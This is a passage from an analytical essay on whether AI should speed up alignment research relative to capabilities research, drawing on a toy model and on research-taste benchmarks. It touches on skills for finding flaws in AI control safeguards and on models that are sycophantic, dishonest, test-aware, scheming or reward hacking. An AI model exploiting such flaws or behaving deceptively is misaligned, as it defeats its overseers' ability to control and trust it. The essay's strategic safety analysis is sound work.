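Counting people is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of work on datasets, but a poor way to estimate the effect of new ideas. If the ten outsiders discover a better way to train models on questions without clear answers, the companies' own 1,000 people can use it too. The critic worries that a technique built for a narrow skill will succeed and companies will then apply it to everything else. According to the reply, general techniques are indeed poor projects for safety researchers, but companies would usually find the good ones themselves. They might find them later, though, and people who worry about timelines want that delay.

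Outsiders' work can also lose its benefit if companies would have done it anyway. If companies come to want better conceptual reasoning, they will improve it without help, and Anthropic has already collaborated on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Greenblatt and Stastny expect companies to solve problems that show up quickly and interfere with ordinary use, so they want safety researchers to concentrate on work that is hard to check. Outsiders have to find something that companies neglect now and will keep neglecting for long enough to matter.

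The reply itself raises a more serious danger. Some skills would help an AI system take power but are of little interest to customers, such as finding flaws in the safeguards that keep an AI system under control. The redundancy argument gives no reassurance about these skills, because no company is trying hard to improve them and an outside group could therefore have a large effect. Alignment researchers have good reasons to want models that can find such flaws, since they need to know where their safeguards are weak.

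### Less time for other safety work

The critic's other main worry is that AI can't easily replace the calendar time needed to campaign for a pause, raise money for a new alignment method or develop ways to verify how other countries use their chips. The critic thinks the models of six months from now would be very useful to an AI company but wouldn't make it much easier for people who work on AI policy in Congress to pass bills.

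AI lobbyists might not help either. AI companies would have the best models and the most computing power, and would probably not use them to argue for a pause. The reply accepts that training models to lobby is a doubtful idea, and suggests training them to judge whether a pause is needed. Better judgement should favour whichever side is right, but it would help only if people in power asked the models for advice and acted on it.

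The amount of calendar time lost depends on the size of the side effect. In the toy model, a 1% increase in the speed of capabilities research loses about a week. Someone who trusts the redundancy argument can accept that in exchange for half a year of extra alignment work. Someone who expects the technique to spread to every company may expect to lose months, and to accept the trade would also have to believe that the extra alignment work is any good.

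### Is skill or trust the bottleneck?

To hand over alignment research, people need a model that is good at it and trustworthy. The critic expects more capable models to be better at the research anyway, but sees no sign that they will also be more trustworthy. Current models can still be sycophantic or dishonest, and training may produce worse faults. On this view, researchers who want AI to take over alignment work should study those faults directly, for example by making models less aware of being tested.

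The reply points out that people already get useful research from imperfectly aligned models. It describes Claude Opus 5.5 as much more helpful than Opus 4.1 for empirical alignment work, and expects ordinary improvements to make models more helpful for conceptual work too. A better assistant would also speed up the study of test awareness and other faults, so the choice between skill and trustworthiness is less sharp than the critic suggests.

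This seems right for as long as people check what the assistant produces. It is less informative about what happens when they stop checking, which is what matters for deference. Trust also affects the speed-up. If AI triples the output of alignment research but people can rely on only half of the result, $a$ is effectively 1.5. With $c = 2$, they get three years of usable work, less than the four they would have had without AI. They could do even worse if they relied on the other half, since errors in this kind of research are hard to catch.

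Greenblatt and Stastny largely set the problem aside by assuming that developers have dealt with scheming separately. Their argument therefore supports improving conceptual skill alongside work on trust, but not prioritizing it over that work.

A LessWrong analysis of the plan adds that the effect of better conceptual skill depends on what the leading company does with it. Because a smaller model would now be good enough, a careful company could stop training sooner and spend the saved time on testing. A company that trains until a fixed date would get the same model as before but with better conceptual skills, which might also help the model scheme. If the company never hands the research over to AI, the people who check the work remain the bottleneck, so the extra skill achieves little. The argument for differential acceleration thus relies on a company being willing to stop early, even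 though competition gives it a strong reason to continue.

### How fast capabilities research is speeding up

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best recent experiment on how well AI chooses research experiments. It aims to measure research taste separately from coding ability. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one GPU. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models.

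For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limits, and without AI help in designing their experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main score is a compute multiplier,

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score}}.$$

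Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, which means it would take about 17 hours to match an expert's result after 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of its lead over the experts is very uncertain. Each attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months throughout. Both can be true if later improvements are harder to find, since a model may reach the expert's level in half the time and then make slow progress for the rest of the run. The multiplier is the better guide to how much sooner a given result will arrive, and the final scores are the better guide to how good the results will be.

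As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing model of AI progress, which moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue and that taste on their tasks is the same as taste at a leading company. They deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check. Owen and Bye found that when agents had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one, the best agent got 15% of the way.

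A compute multiplier of 2.3 is also not the same as $c = 2.3$, because companies still have to build data centres, train large models and decide which problems to work on. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. The technology site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

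Within weeks, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression. He told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them in five weeks. The two statements can both be true if AI mostly helped Google finish and release models faster, without yet changing the long-run rate of progress. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, though the assessment may also have missed recent changes.

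Outsiders have trouble settling such questions. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because other companies could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent the public from checking the best evidence on how fast AI is speeding up capabilities research. Even after seeing the evidence, METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

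Some public measures track activity more than progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes measures of how much researchers use agents, how many lines of code they change and how many experiments they run, as well as an index of model capability. A company could run twice as many experiments and learn little more from them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

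### Nobody has measured the speed-up for alignment

There seems to be no comparable figure for $a$, and forecasters rarely distinguish it from $c$. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* collects several forecasts. In one, experts gave a 20% chance that AI would make AI research three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave 8%. All the forecasts treat AI research as a single activity, so we can't tell from them whether alignment will gain more or less than the rest of AI research.

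The studies of automated alignment researchers don't provide the number either, because the people in them worked under tighter limits than the agents. In the April study they had far fewer hours, and in the August study they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Both studies also used problems that can be scored automatically, and capabilities researchers can use the same kind of agent on problems like that. A large speed-up on such problems would probably raise $a$ and $c$ together. One of the tasks in TasteVal is about protecting models against adversarial prompts, which many people would count as alignment research.

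Evidence on whether AI systems can choose what to study is less encouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, which is hard to distinguish from 60% with so few pairs.

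The human figure comes from researchers who talked through their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark keeps only the judgements in which they felt strong confidence. Before these discussions, they agreed no more often than chance. The models had no opportunity to discuss their judgements. So the result shows that Fable 5 couldn't anticipate the researchers' considered view, but it also shows how little alignment researchers agree at first about which projects are worthwhile. That disagreement will make progress in the field hard to measure, whether or not researchers use AI.

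A direct estimate of $a$ would need a fairer comparison. Researchers could list alignment projects, assign AI help to half of them at random, and have judges rate the results without knowing which projects got help. That would work for projects that end in a tested method. Judges would probably disagree about conceptual projects, so the estimate would be least reliable for the work that Oesterheld and his colleagues most want to speed up.

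### Slowing capabilities instead

The ratio $a/c$ also improves if capabilities research slows down. Carlsmith wants such a slowdown even if developers manage to automate alignment research. In the toy model, suppose an agreement holds $c$ at 1, which doubles the calendar time left from two years to four. The agreement would probably lower $a$ too, since alignment researchers would have to wait for better assistants. But even if $a$ fell from 3 to 2, they would complete eight years' worth of work instead of six. Legislators and campaigners would also have more time, which speeding up alignment research cannot give them.

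Greenblatt and Stastny think developers should ideally show that each more capable system is safe before building it, but they consider this unlikely. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something similar. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

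Such an agreement needs a measure that rival companies will accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th word of a text with $N$ words, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks.

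Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of text. Reinforcement learning also encourages reward hacking, so the limit could slow one route to dangerous capabilities and encourage another that is harder to align.
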